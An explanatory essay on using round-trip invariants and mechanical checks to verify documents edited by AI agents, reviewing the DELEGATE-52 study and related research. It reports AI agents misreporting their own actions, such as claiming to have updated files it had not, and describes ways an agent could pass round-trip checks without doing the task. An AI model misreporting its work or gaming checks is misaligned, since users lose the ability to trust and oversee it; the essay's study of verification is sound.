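# Round-trip invariants as a check on work delegated to AI agents

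## Delegated document work and checks that need no answer key

A round-trip invariant is a test for an edited document that needs no answer key. Someone asks an AI system to make an edit and then undo it, and a program compares the result with the original. If the system splits a list of expenses into separate files by category and then merges them again, every expense should still be there. Other mechanical checks also test whether relations that should survive an edit still hold, such as whether a total matches the sum of its parts. These checks matter because people now hand whole documents to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that can open files, change them and run programs over many steps without asking at each one.

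### Why rereading is not enough

Delegated work is work a person hands to an AI agent without reviewing every step. For example, a treasurer might ask an agent to regroup the year's expenses by project, or a researcher might ask it to put a bibliography in another journal's style. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* that the models they tested damage documents over long series of edits. They also note that people who delegate may lack the expertise or time to review the changes.

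Most of the figures on how often people delegate come from programming. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about a fifth of their sessions, and that experienced users grant more autonomy. Neither figure covers office documents, where people may delegate less.

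*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a dilemma for organisations that delegate work to AI. Experts who check every output still spend time on every task, which defeats the purpose of delegating, but unchecked output may fall below the organisation's own standard. The paper proposes that experts grade the AI's work on pilot tasks, and that their grades be used to calibrate a statistical rule for releasing later answers unread. This gives an organisation grounds for trusting a class of answers, but the treasurer with one returned file needs a test of that file.

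A quick skim is probably not enough to catch the errors that matter most. Mittal and colleagues built short scenarios of delegation going wrong from Reddit posts, then asked 73 experienced users how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice. Participants considered the more severe failures harder to notice. These are opinions about scenarios, not measured detection rates, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure. Still, the posts themselves contain many failures that a skim would miss. In about a tenth of the 6,623 failures the researchers extracted, users described an agent that had misreported its own actions. One user discovered only later that the agent had failed to update one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had.

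*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that review capacity does not grow just because a fleet of agents can produce more patches, though it concedes that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work for long stretches. Programmers can partly replace careful reading with unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and compare its result with an expected one. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that these tests may not suit the task or the user's expertise, and that users still verify output in tedious, manual ways. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that as people inspect less, accountability depends more on whatever infrastructure replaces the inspection.

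### The oracle problem

Even with a free afternoon, the treasurer would have no correct version to compare the regrouped file with, because nobody would have asked for the file if one already existed.

Software testers know this as the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever tells a tester the right output for a given input. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey from 2015, treat an oracle as a function *D* that accepts or rejects a record of a program's inputs and outputs. They set it against an ideal oracle *G*, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer and which nobody has except in trivial cases. Two properties then describe how good *D* is:

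- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*, so that everything it accepts is right.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*, so that it accepts everything that is right.

Practical checks are rarely both sound and complete. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A tester can check that every year the function reports as a leap year is divisible by 4. This check is complete because every correct function passes it. It is not sound, because a faulty function that reports 1900 as a leap year can also pass, since 1900 is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year. Most of the checks on edited documents are similar in that a failure is strong evidence that something went wrong, but a pass does not establish that the edit is correct.

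Some checks can be run without knowing any correct output. A metamorphic relation is a rule linking the outputs for two related inputs. Barr and colleagues give the exponential function as an example. Since *e*<sup>*a*</sup> × *e*<sup>−*a*</sup> = 1, a tester can run a program on 0.3 and −0.3 and check whether the two results multiply to 1, without knowing what either result should be. Similarly, a round trip lets a tester check an agent's work without knowing in advance what the edited document should look like, because the document should match the original once the agent has undone the edit.

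Unlike a newly written program, an edited document also has an earlier version to check against. Testers checking a modified program assume that the previous version can serve as an oracle for its existing functions. When the requirements have changed, Barr and colleagues use a new oracle for the cases the change covers and keep the old one for the rest. Similarly, the treasurer already has most of the answer key, because the old text is the right output for everything the request was not supposed to touch.

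### A small ledger

Laban and colleagues included a real ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit, among their documents. A much smaller, invented ledger is enough to show what the checks can do. Each of its five entries has two equal sides, one for the account the money leaves and one for the account it enters.

| Entry | Out of | Into |
|---|---|---|
| Grant received | Grants 1,000 | Cash 1,000 |
| Paper | Cash 40 | Office 40 |
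| Train fare | Cash 60 | Travel 60 |
| Pizza | Cash 120 | Events 120 |
| Server | Cash 80 | Hosting 80 |

Closing cash is 1,000 − 40 − 60 − 120 − 80 = 700. A program calculates this figure from the entries whenever someone asks for it, and the file does not store it.

The program can do so because the ledger has a parser, which either turns text into a structured object or rejects it. Here the object is a list of five entries, each with two accounts and two amounts. If one of the amounts is missing, the parser rejects the file. Parsing is a more useful check for strict formats, whose parsers reject many damaged files, than for plain text, where a program accepts anything made of characters.

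Some formats are executable, meaning a computer can run them, so a tester can check behaviour as well as form. Python programs and spreadsheets with formulas are examples. If the ledger is a spreadsheet with a formula for closing cash, a tester can raise the pizza entry to 130 and check that the total falls to 690. If an agent has replaced the formula with the typed number 700, the total won't change, though a person rereading the sheet would see nothing wrong. Running a file reveals its behaviour only on the inputs someone tries, and a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves correctly.

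Comparing two versions of the ledger requires deciding which differences matter. Two versions are semantically equivalent if their content is the same apart from differences that don't matter, such as spacing. Laban and colleagues test for this by parsing both documents and comparing the resulting objects. In their recipe example, 200 g of butter and 0.2 kg of butter count as the same, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers the score sharply. The method can't detect changes to content the parser skips. If the treasurer has written "ask for the receipt" beside the train fare and the parser skips comments, an agent can delete the note and the two versions will still count as equivalent.

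An invariant is a relation that must still hold after any edit. In a ledger, one invariant is that the two sides of every entry are equal. A closing cash balance of 700 is not an invariant, because a legitimate edit might record a new payment. A better candidate is that closing cash agrees with the bank statement for the same date, ignoring payments still being processed by the bank. Someone has to choose these relations, and people make mistakes in choosing them. Daikon, a tool that Barr and colleagues describe, proposes invariants by monitoring a program's runs and keeping the relations that no run has violated. In an experiment they cite, people misclassified half of the incorrect invariants that Daikon had proposed for a set of Java programs.

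If an agent accidentally deletes the whole pizza entry, the file still parses, and it passes the balance check because each of the four remaining entries has equal sides. Closing cash is now 820, but nothing in the file shows that this is wrong. Someone can find the error only by comparing the file with a second document, either the bank statement, which shows 700, or the old ledger, which still has the pizza entry.

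The two comparisons catch different errors. Suppose the agent deletes the pizza and also changes the paper from 40 to 160 on both sides. Every entry balances and closing cash is 700 again, which matches the bank's closing balance, but a comparison with the old file reveals both errors. Checking against the bank would also miss a change in the pizza's category from Events to Travel, because the bank doesn't record the treasurer's categories. Comparing with the old file misses errors that were already in it. If the treasurer originally typed 120 for a pizza order that cost 102, an agent that makes no errors of its own will preserve the mistake and the comparison will show no difference, but the bank statement would show the correct amount.

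### Five questions about an edited file

Suppose the treasurer asks for the train fare to be moved from Travel to Events. We might want to know five things about the file that comes back.

1. Does it parse? An entry that has lost an amount fails.
2. Is it internally consistent? An entry with 60 out of Cash and 600 into Events parses, and fails.
3. Did the old content survive? A ledger without its pizza can pass both tests above, and fails.
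4. Did the requested change happen? A ledger returned untouched passes everything so far, and fails.
5. Is the change right? If the journey was to a supplier and not to an event, the train fare belonged under Travel all along.

A program can usually check parsing and consistency using only the new file and the format's rules. To test survival, it also needs the old file and a statement of what the request allowed to change. It can check whether the requested change happened only if someone has stated the request as an exact condition, which is easy for "Move the train fare to Events" but not for "tidy up the travel spending." Whether the change is right depends on facts about the train journey that neither version of the file contains. A program could consult a ticket or a calendar if it had one, but someone would then have to trust that record as the oracle.

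*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how far careful programming can take the first four. It has 210 editing tasks on spreadsheets, Word documents, slides and PDFs, each with its own checking program. The programs test the file's native structure (whether formulas still run, for instance), look for keywords that the requested text must contain, and confirm that specified elements outside the edit are intact. A doctoral student in computer science inspected 128 of the results and agreed with the program on 122. Of the other six, three were bad files that had passed and three were good files that had failed. When the researchers deliberately introduced 180 faults into files that had passed, the programs detected 174. These are good results, but someone has to know in advance what each task requires to write its program, and the treasurer's request comes without one. Keywords are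 also a weak test of meaning, since a paragraph can contain all the expected words and still draw the wrong conclusion.

Even the survival of old content is harder to check when several people share a file. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is retitling a paper. Before it finishes, a human author rewrites a passage elsewhere in the file. The agent then saves the full text it read at the start, changing only the title. The paper compiles and the title is correct, but the human author's revision is lost. Comparing the saved file with the version the agent read would not reveal the loss, because that version never contained the revision. The check has to use the version that existed just before the agent saved. *RevGuard* therefore distinguishes between valid and authorised edits. An edit is valid if the resulting file meets its structural and task requirements,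 and authorised if it stays within the scope the user intended. Successful compilation is evidence that an edit is valid, but not that it is authorised.

The biggest limitation of round-trip checks is that an agent can preserve content without doing the task correctly, for example by returning every file untouched. Laban and colleagues' corruption scores measure preservation, and Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which clarifies that study, states that the measure "did not include task completion or user satisfaction".

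None of this settles whether a format that permits such checks makes an agent's work easier to oversee. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* sets a demanding standard: "Verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance." A ledger comes close to meeting it for lost entries and unequal sides, which a program can check instantly. But the program can't check whether the train fare is in the right category, and a treasurer who has just seen four tests pass may be less inclined to look.

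It is also unclear whether the checks can extend to documents written mainly in prose. A program can follow a contract's numbered clauses and cross-references. If an agent changes "thirty days" to "sixty days" in a payment clause, the sentence is still grammatical, but comparing it with the old contract exposes the change. If the agent was asked to put the clause into plain language, however, nearly every word was supposed to change, and the program would need some way to tell that the new sentence still means thirty days.

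## What a successful round trip shows and what it misses

A round trip starts from an original document *s*. A forward step *f* makes the requested edit, and a backward step *g* tries to undo it:

*t* = *f*(*s*), then *s*′ = *g*(*t*)

A similarity function scores how closely the returned document matches the original, from 0 to 1. If both steps work perfectly, sim(*s*, *s*′) = 1. Laban and colleagues use the same language model for both steps but start a new session for each, so the model cannot see the original while undoing the edit. Because a model can give a different answer each time, *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) averages the similarity over several attempts.

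If *g* undoes *f* on every possible document, then *f* loses no information. Suppose *f* turned two different ledgers into the same file. With only that file to work from, *g* would return the same ledger both times and be wrong at least once. So *f* must give different documents different results, a property called injectivity. If the similarity function ignores something, such as comments, *f* could lose it and the round trip would still pass.

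One successful round trip proves much less than success on every document, which nobody can test. A backward step that always printed the treasurer's ledger, regardless of its input, would pass on that ledger. More realistically, a model may guess the original from the surrounding context. Allamanis and colleagues measured this in a test where a model describes a piece of code in words and then rewrites the code from its own description. They repeated the backward step with an uninformative placeholder in place of the description. Google's PaLM 2-S restored working code 8.3% of the time with its descriptions and 8.5% with the placeholder, so the descriptions did not help. DeepSeekCoder-33B restored working code 40.2% of the time with its descriptions and 9.8% with the placeholder.

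Restoring every document would not show that *f* did what the treasurer asked, because the equation *g*(*f*(*s*)) = *s* does not include the request. For example, an agent could make the right edit and then swap the words "Travel" and "Events" throughout, and later swap them back before undoing the edit. Every ledger would be restored exactly, even though the edited files were wrong.

A pass does show that the forward step was right in one case, when the backward step *g* is a fixed program that restores the original from a correct edit and never turns two different files into the same ledger. Only one file can then lead back to *s*, and it must be the correct edit.

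### The misfiled train fare

Suppose the treasurer asks an agent to split the ledger into one file per category. Laban and colleagues use this edit on the Hack Club ledger, and their backward step merges the files. The agent mistakenly puts the train fare in the Events file, so spending on events appears to be 180 instead of 120 and the Travel file is empty.

Whether the merge exposes the mistake depends on where the files record the category.

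| How the merge finds the category | Line in the Events file | Entry after the merge | Matches the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the file name | Train fare, 60 | Train fare, Events 60 | No |
| From a field on each line | Train fare, Travel 60 | Train fare, Travel 60 | Yes |

If each line kept its own category field, the merge collects the lines regardless of which file they were in. All 3,125 ways to distribute five entries among five files merge into the original ledger, but only one is the split the treasurer asked for.

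A direct check on the intermediate files catches the error without any merge. A program tests two conditions:

1. Together, the files contain every original entry exactly once, unchanged.
2. The category on each line matches the name of the file it is in.

The train fare fails the second condition. If the agent had also changed the field to "Events", the entry would fail the first. Only the correct split meets both, so for this edit the direct check is as good as an answer key. The check is easy because of the category field, which also kept the round trip from exposing the error. Without that field, the program would have to look up each entry in the old ledger. But someone has to write new conditions for each kind of edit, whereas one program for comparing ledgers works for every round trip.

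### Other misleading results

An agent can pass a round-trip check by returning every file untouched, so Laban and colleagues have to assume that models attempt the edits. To test this, they had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 steps, and it judged 93.8% to be full or partial attempts. They deliberately sampled across high and low scores, so 93.8% isn't the rate in ordinary use, but it suggests that the models they tested rarely took this shortcut.

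An agent can also change the document while keeping a copy of the original. It might save the five category files beside the old ledger, then "merge" them by deleting the new files. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) note in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* that any function *A*(*x*) becomes trivial to reverse if the output includes the input, as in *B*(*x*) = (*x*, *A*(*x*)). For this reason, Laban and colleagues exclude edits that only add material to a document.

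Some poor edits are easy to reverse. An agent that splits the ledger into two files, income and spending, has not done what the treasurer asked, but it will have little trouble merging them. In the audit, GPT 5.4 classed 16.7% of steps as only partly carried out. The share was still 9.5% in round trips that scored 98% or more. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may overstate what the models can do.

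Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the ledger is in dollars, the treasurer asks for euros, and the correct rate is 0.90 euros to the dollar. A model that uses 0.80 turns the 60-dollar train fare into 48 euros instead of 54. Converting back at the same wrong rate gives 60 dollars again. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) describes a similar case in machine translation. An online system translated "tit for tat" word for word into meaningless Portuguese, "melharuco para o tat", and then back into perfect English.

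Laban and colleagues consider the chance of errors cancelling negligible because language models make random errors, which are unlikely to be exact opposites. This is reasonable for slips such as a dropped entry, but less convincing for a wrong exchange rate, which the model may well use in both directions. *Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) applies the method to diffusion models that predict a sequence step by step and can also run in reverse. It treats a good round trip as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a prediction, because errors can cancel.

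A backward step may even repair the damage. If the agent drops the amount on the Cash side of the train fare, the Travel file is faulty, but a model merging the files can infer the missing amount from the 60 on the other side. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, tested this kind of repair on translated manuals for farm machinery. Oksanen planted errors in the translations, such as a "must" weakened to "should", and had a small language model translate them back into English for comparison with the original manual. The model was then trained on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer, which contained, word for word, 69% of the passages in one test manual and 42% in the other. After training, the model's translation-quality scores rose, but its back-translations hid many errors that had been visible before, above all weakened obligations. A reader comparing the English texts would have seen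 the correct "must" and had no reason to suspect the translation.

Laban and colleagues exclude cancellation and repair by assuming that errors in the forward step survive the backward step. They report that when they inspected the documents, low scores corresponded to real damage. This supports trusting a failed round trip, but it is little evidence for trusting a successful one, because hidden errors would be among the high scores.

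When a round trip fails, it may be unclear which step was at fault. Somers describes an English sentence, "Select this link to look at our home page", that came back from Italian as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page", even though the Italian was quite acceptable. *SemMT* (2020), which describes a method for testing translation software, raises the same concern that a round trip tests two systems at once. For the treasurer, a failed merge could mean that the category files are wrong or that the agent merged correct files badly. The direct check can tell these apart because it covers only the category files.

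### Edits with no way back

"The group spent 300 on four items" correctly summarizes both the treasurer's spending and a different ledger in which the paper and the train fare cost 50 each. The backward step has only that sentence to work from, so it cannot restore both ledgers. A good summary leaves out details, so it should fail a round trip unless the model correctly guesses them.

Improving the style of a report is harder to check with a round trip. There are many good ways to do it, and the instruction "undo the improvement" does not identify the original wording. A similarity function that compared only meaning would have to judge meaning reliably, and it would not measure whether the style had improved.

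Laban and colleagues leave out both kinds of edit, although they make some lossy edits reversible by having the model record the missing information in a separate file. This is a serious restriction, because people often delegate summarising and rewriting, and good scores on reversible edits may not carry over to these tasks.

### From machine translation to code

In 2005, Somers examined round-trip translation, which people who couldn't read a foreign language were already using to judge free online translators. Somers ran four texts of about 100 sentences each through five systems and back, then scored both the translations and the returned texts with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference version. The two sets of scores were essentially uncorrelated (*r* = −0.04). Another measure of word overlap gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers still considered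 too low to be useful. One reason for the weak correlation was that the systems translated difficult sentences word for word, and reversing this recovered most of the original words. Van Zaanen and Zwarts also rejected the method after trying it with several translation engines in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*.

Somers cautioned that both measures reward matching words even in sentences that make no sense, and that human ratings might give a different result. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) reports that a 2010 reassessment did find a different result, a significant positive correlation between people's ratings of round-trip and one-way translations.

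The method looks even better with modern models. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compared six variants of open-weight models and found a correlation of 0.94 between their ranking by round-trip score and their ranking by user ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. With only six variants, two rankings that differ by one swapped pair of neighbours have this correlation. The paper also tested passages known to cause trouble in round trips. When told to translate faithfully, models reproduced awkward phrasing instead of silently correcting it, which suggests that the repairs Oksanen saw are not inevitable.

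But ranking models is easier than checking a document. Oksanen cites earlier work in which round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole translation systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. Lucky passes and unlucky failures can average out over thousands of sentences, but the treasurer has only one file to check.

With code, researchers can test the result instead of counting matching words. Allamanis and colleagues had a model describe a passage of code in at most 128 characters, replaced the passage with the description, and had the model write the code again. They then ran unit tests to check whether the new version worked. Across seven models, the round-trip results correlated at 0.96 with the share of standard programming problems each model solved on its first attempt. But the round trip was much harder. DeepSeekCoder-33B solved 75.6% of the standard problems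 but completed only 40.2% of the round trips, partly because its descriptions lacked the worked examples that the standard problems include.

*ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025) tested eight models on chains of up to three round trips, starting from ten news-style paragraphs and ten programming problems, all written by a language model. In each round trip, the model translated a paragraph into another language and back, or rewrote a program and then reversed the change. The study compared the paragraphs' meaning using embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, and compared programs by running them on the same 20 inputs. GPT-4o-mini had the best translation score after three round trips, at 98.0 out of 100, and Qwen-2.5-32B had the best programming score, at 85.1.

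These scores depend heavily on the similarity function. Switching from embeddings to BLEU lowered GPT-4o-mini's translation score from 98.0 to 68.0. BLEU penalises harmless rewording, but an embedding may barely change when "thirty days" becomes "sixty days", so neither score measures how many facts survived. Scores usually fell as the chain grew longer, but Llama-3.1-70B scored higher on programming after three round trips than after two. Hong and colleagues suggest that it may have corrected its own earlier bugs, which would be another case of a later step hiding an earlier error.

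Maveli and colleagues avoided the problem of choosing a similarity function by requiring exact copies. They gave 15 models 250 short inputs, such as log files and tables, and asked them to carry out four lossless compression methods without running any code. The simplest, run-length encoding, replaces "aaab" with "three a's, one b". A program can calculate the correct compressed version, so the researchers could score encoding and decoding separately. With five attempts at each, the strongest model, QwQ-32B, got run-length encoding right for 57.6% of inputs and decoding right for 53.2%. With arithmetic coding, which turns a whole text into a single number, it got encoding right for 27.6% and decoding right for 2.3%. No model correctly encoded any input with Huffman's method, which gives common symbols shorter codes, and QwQ-32B still encoded none correctly after further training on worked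 examples.

The models were all fairly small, with at most 33 billion parameters, and in practice an agent would run a compression program instead. The results still help in interpreting round trips because they show how much a model's accuracy can differ between encoding and decoding. With arithmetic coding, most failed round trips of a correctly encoded text would come from decoding errors.

### Using a different model for the backward step

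Allamanis and colleagues deliberately used the same model for both steps, because a model that writes code well will still get poor results if a different model gives it confusing descriptions. The drawback is that a single model may make the same mistake in both directions, as with the exchange rate.

Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, compared the two arrangements. One model turned an arithmetic expression, such as (*A* + *B*) × *C*, into a word problem, and a second model tried to recover the expression from it alone. A filter rejected any word problem containing mathematical notation, so the first model couldn't copy the expression. An algebra program checked whether the recovered expression was equivalent to the original. The researchers tested every pairing of 16 models, including each model with itself, on 2,450 expressions.

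In the best result, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 92.9% of the expressions from word problems written by GPT-5, while GPT-5 recovered 91.3% from its own. For each of the four frontier models in the study, at least one other model did better on its word problems than it did itself, if only slightly. If models relied on private conventions, we would expect each to do best on its own problems, so this is some reassurance about using the same model for both steps, but only for arithmetic. The experiment also had no separate way to identify faulty word problems that a model happened to interpret correctly.

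A poor choice of partner mattered much more. Gemma 3 27B recovered 64.8% of the expressions from Gemini 3.1 Pro's word problems. When Gemma wrote the problems and Gemini recovered the expressions, the success rate was 4.4%.

Having 16 readers also helped the researchers assign blame. If at least one reader recovered the expression, they treated the word problem as sound and blamed the readers that failed. If none did, they blamed the writer. By this rule, writers were responsible for at least 73.6% of all failures, but readers were responsible for 60% to 97% of failures on the frontier models' word problems. Many of those readers were small models, but people are also likely to use a cheap model to check an expensive one in practice, and a treasurer who did so should expect many false alarms.

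Oksanen's experiment shows that using a separate model doesn't necessarily make the check independent. The back-translator had not written the faulty translations, but it had been trained on manuals full of the same sentences, so it could often produce the right English even from a faulty translation. Before this training, it exposed more errors. For the same reason, an agent that has worked on the treasurer's previous ledgers may be a poor choice for the backward step, even if it took no part in the split.

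Oksanen also trained a copy of the model to read the English and the translation together and report differences directly. It detected most of the planted errors but was weak on changed units, and most of its alerts on real Finnish translations were false. Oksanen describes two studies of how back-translation affects users. In one, back-translations from a general-purpose system helped English speakers decide whether Spanish translations were fit to share. In the other, with 52 users, back-translation raised people's confidence in their translations without making the translations better.

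A different model is therefore a better check only if it is good at the backward step and can't easily guess the original. For edits that an ordinary program can reverse, the program is a better check than either model. A short program can merge the treasurer's files, taking each category from the file name and rejecting any line with a missing amount. It won't fill in missing information, and if someone has already tested it on correct files, a failure points to the agent's split. But if the agent has put a contract's payment clause into plain language, no program can restore the original legal wording, so another model or a person has to do the backward step.

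## The DELEGATE-52 experiment on delegated editing

Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research published the corruption scores from the DELEGATE-52 experiment in April 2026. In the experiment, a language model makes a series of round trips, each starting from the output of the previous one. After ten round trips, three of the strongest models of the time had damaged or lost about a quarter of the content on average. All 19 models tested date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced the strongest of them.

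### How the experiment works

DELEGATE-52 covers 52 kinds of document, or domains, including accounting ledgers, recipes, crystallography files and music notation. The researchers built 310 work environments, six for nearly every domain. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one), usually from GitHub, a site where people share code and other files. It also contains one to five distractors, which are files on a related topic that no edit needs. Together, the distractors total 8,000 to 12,000 tokens.

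The experiment has 2,125 edit tasks, about seven per environment, and each pairs a forward instruction with a backward one. The researchers wrote the tasks by imagining who might use each document, such as an auditor, a grant writer or a board treasurer for a ledger. The instructions never mention that someone will later reverse the edit.

Each domain has its own parser and scoring program. To test these programs, the researchers removed *K* of a document's *N* blocks and required the score to be no higher than 1 − *K*/*N*, so a ledger that has lost one of five entries can score at most 0.8. They also ran every edit five times with GPT 5.2 and five times with GPT 5 Mini. If both models scored below 80%, a language model judged whether the fault lay in the scoring program, the instructions or the models, and the researchers repaired or deleted whatever was faulty. This keeps impossible edits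 from lowering a model's score, though it may also have removed a few edits that were possible but hard.

Each step runs in a new session. If *s*<sub>0</sub> is the original document, round trip number *i* produces

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = *g*<sub>*i*</sub>(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*<sub>*i*−1</sub>))

and the score at that point is sim(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>*i*</sub>). The comparison is always with the original, so damage from the third round trip still lowers the score after the tenth, unless a later step happens to repair it. The model works through all the edits in an environment in random order before any of them comes up again.

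Ten round trips make 20 interactions, but half of these are instructions to undo an edit, which a real treasurer would seldom give. Results after 20 interactions are therefore not equivalent to results after 20 ordinary requests.

### One round trip against ten

The table gives scores for six of the models. It also gives the share of runs with at least one critical failure, which Laban and colleagues define as a single round trip that lowers the score by ten points or more.

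| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a critical failure by 2 | By 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 15.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 21.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 25.3% | 79.5% |

GPT 5.4's later round trips did less proportional damage, on average, than its first. It finished at 71.5%. If every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first, it would have finished at 0.943<sup>10</sup>, or about 56%.

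The first score also doesn't reliably predict which model will do better. GPT 5 had critical failures in 14.9% of first round trips, compared with 18.5% for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. By the third round trip the order had reversed, and 42.1% of GPT 5's runs had included a critical failure, compared with 33.7% of Kimi's. By the tenth, the figures were 71.5% and 61.3%. GPT 5's drops in score added up to 54.9 points per run, and Kimi's to 42.8.

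The first round trip tests one kind of edit on an undamaged document. Later round trips test other kinds of edit on a document that earlier steps may have damaged. Sometimes the model could no longer follow an instruction because the content it referred to was gone. A model that edits undamaged files well may do badly with damaged ones, and a single round trip won't show this.

Scores were rising quickly from one model to the next. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o finished at 14.7. GPT 5.1 came out a year later and finished at 60.5, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, finished at 71.5. Later models have very likely improved on this, but we can't tell from the April scores by how much.

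### A few large failures

Models restored the document almost perfectly in some round trips and lost 10 to 30 points or more in a few others. These critical failures caused between 81% and 97% of all the damage, depending on the model, so the averages decline more gradually than individual runs do. The stronger models had fewer critical failures and had them later, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

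GPT 5.4 lost an average of 26.4 points per run to critical failures. Since 44.8% of its runs had none, the rest must have lost about 48 points each on average. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives about 50 points. GPT 5.4's final average of 71.5 therefore describes individual files poorly, because many came back nearly intact and others lost around half their content.

These figures add up every drop in score and ignore any later rise. GPT 5.4's drops total 32.7 points per run, but its final score was only 28.5 points below perfect. The model must have regained about four points, perhaps because a later step repaired earlier damage.

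The researchers also separated deletion, where content goes missing, from corruption, where it is still there but wrong. For 38 of the domains they counted elements such as ledger entries before and after a round trip:

- coverage = the number of elements returned ÷ the number in the original, capped at 1
- deletion = 1 − coverage
- corruption = coverage − score

Suppose the treasurer's five-entry ledger comes back with four entries, one of which has a wrong amount, and scores 0.6. Coverage is 0.8, so deletion and corruption each account for 0.2 of the loss. The method can misclassify deletion as corruption. If the agent had invented an entry to replace the missing one, the count would still be five, and the entire loss of 0.4 would appear as corruption.

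Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage by GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The difference was smaller in a second analysis that labeled each failure, where deletion made up 43% of GPT 4o's failures and 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The two results are compatible if weaker models' deletions tend to be large, since a file that breaks off halfway counts as one failure but loses many points.

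Combining these shares with the final scores gives a rough estimate of how the models differ. GPT 4o lost about 85 points, perhaps 60 to deletion and 25 to corruption. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 27, with 6 or 7 to deletion and 20 to corruption. If the shares hold for all 52 domains, most of the difference between the two models is in deletion, and the newer model corrupted nearly as much as the older one. This comparison slightly understates Claude Opus 4.6's advantage on corruption, because GPT 4o deleted so much that it had less left to corrupt.

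### What this means for spot checks

Checking an agent's first few pieces of work carefully and then relaxing, as many people would, can miss later failures. With GPT 5.4, 86% of runs had no critical failure in the first round trip, but 41% of all runs had their first critical failure in a later one.

Checking one round trip at random is not much better. If a run of ten round trips has a single critical failure, a person who compares the files before and after one of them has a one in ten chance of finding it. Comparing the latest file with the original would reveal the damage no matter which round trip caused it, because every round trip in the experiment is supposed to end with the original document. A real ledger gains new entries and categories over the year, so the treasurer would have to keep each version and compare it with the next.

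Checking a sample of entries can work well if the sample is random. Suppose a ledger of 100 entries comes back with ten wrong amounts, a ten-point drop if the score is the share of correct entries. A treasurer who compares five randomly chosen entries with the old ledger has a 58% chance of missing all ten errors. With 20 entries, the chance falls to about 10%. But if only one amount is wrong, a sample of 20 will miss it 80% of the time, and one wrong amount may be enough to mislead an auditor.

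The shift from deletion to corruption makes skimming less useful. Laban and colleagues suggest that people may notice deletion because the document shrinks. A treasurer can also check for missing entries by counting them, but a wrong amount changes neither the number of entries nor the length of the file.

### Larger files, more clutter and varied work

To study the effect of document size, the researchers took a document of about 10,000 tokens from each of five domains and made five smaller versions of each, keeping the mix of categories the same. GPT 5.4 then made the same six edits to every version, without distractors.

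| Document size in tokens | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 2,000 | 98.4 | 89.9 |
| 4,000 | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 6,000 | 98.7 | 72.3 |
| 8,000 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| 10,000 | 90.1 | 59.9 |

With only five documents of each size, the scores after one round trip are noisy, and the 6,000-token documents scored higher than the smallest ones. The trend is clear after ten round trips, when each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 3.6 points, five times as much as after one round trip.

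Giving an agent a long ledger in pieces might help, but it carries its own risk if the agent has to do the dividing. In a separate test of about 15,000 single round trips with GPT 5.2, edits that involved splitting and merging tended to score lower than others, as did edits that involved classification. Both correlations were very weak (−0.08), so the kind of operation explains little by itself. Combining operations seems to matter more, since average scores fell from 94.0% for edits with one operation to 82.6% for edits with five.

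Distractors did little harm at first. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 after ten. GPT 4.1 scored slightly lower without them after one round trip but higher by the end.

| Model | Final score in the main experiment | Without distractors | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 77.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 74.5 | 63.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 52.1 |
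| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 |

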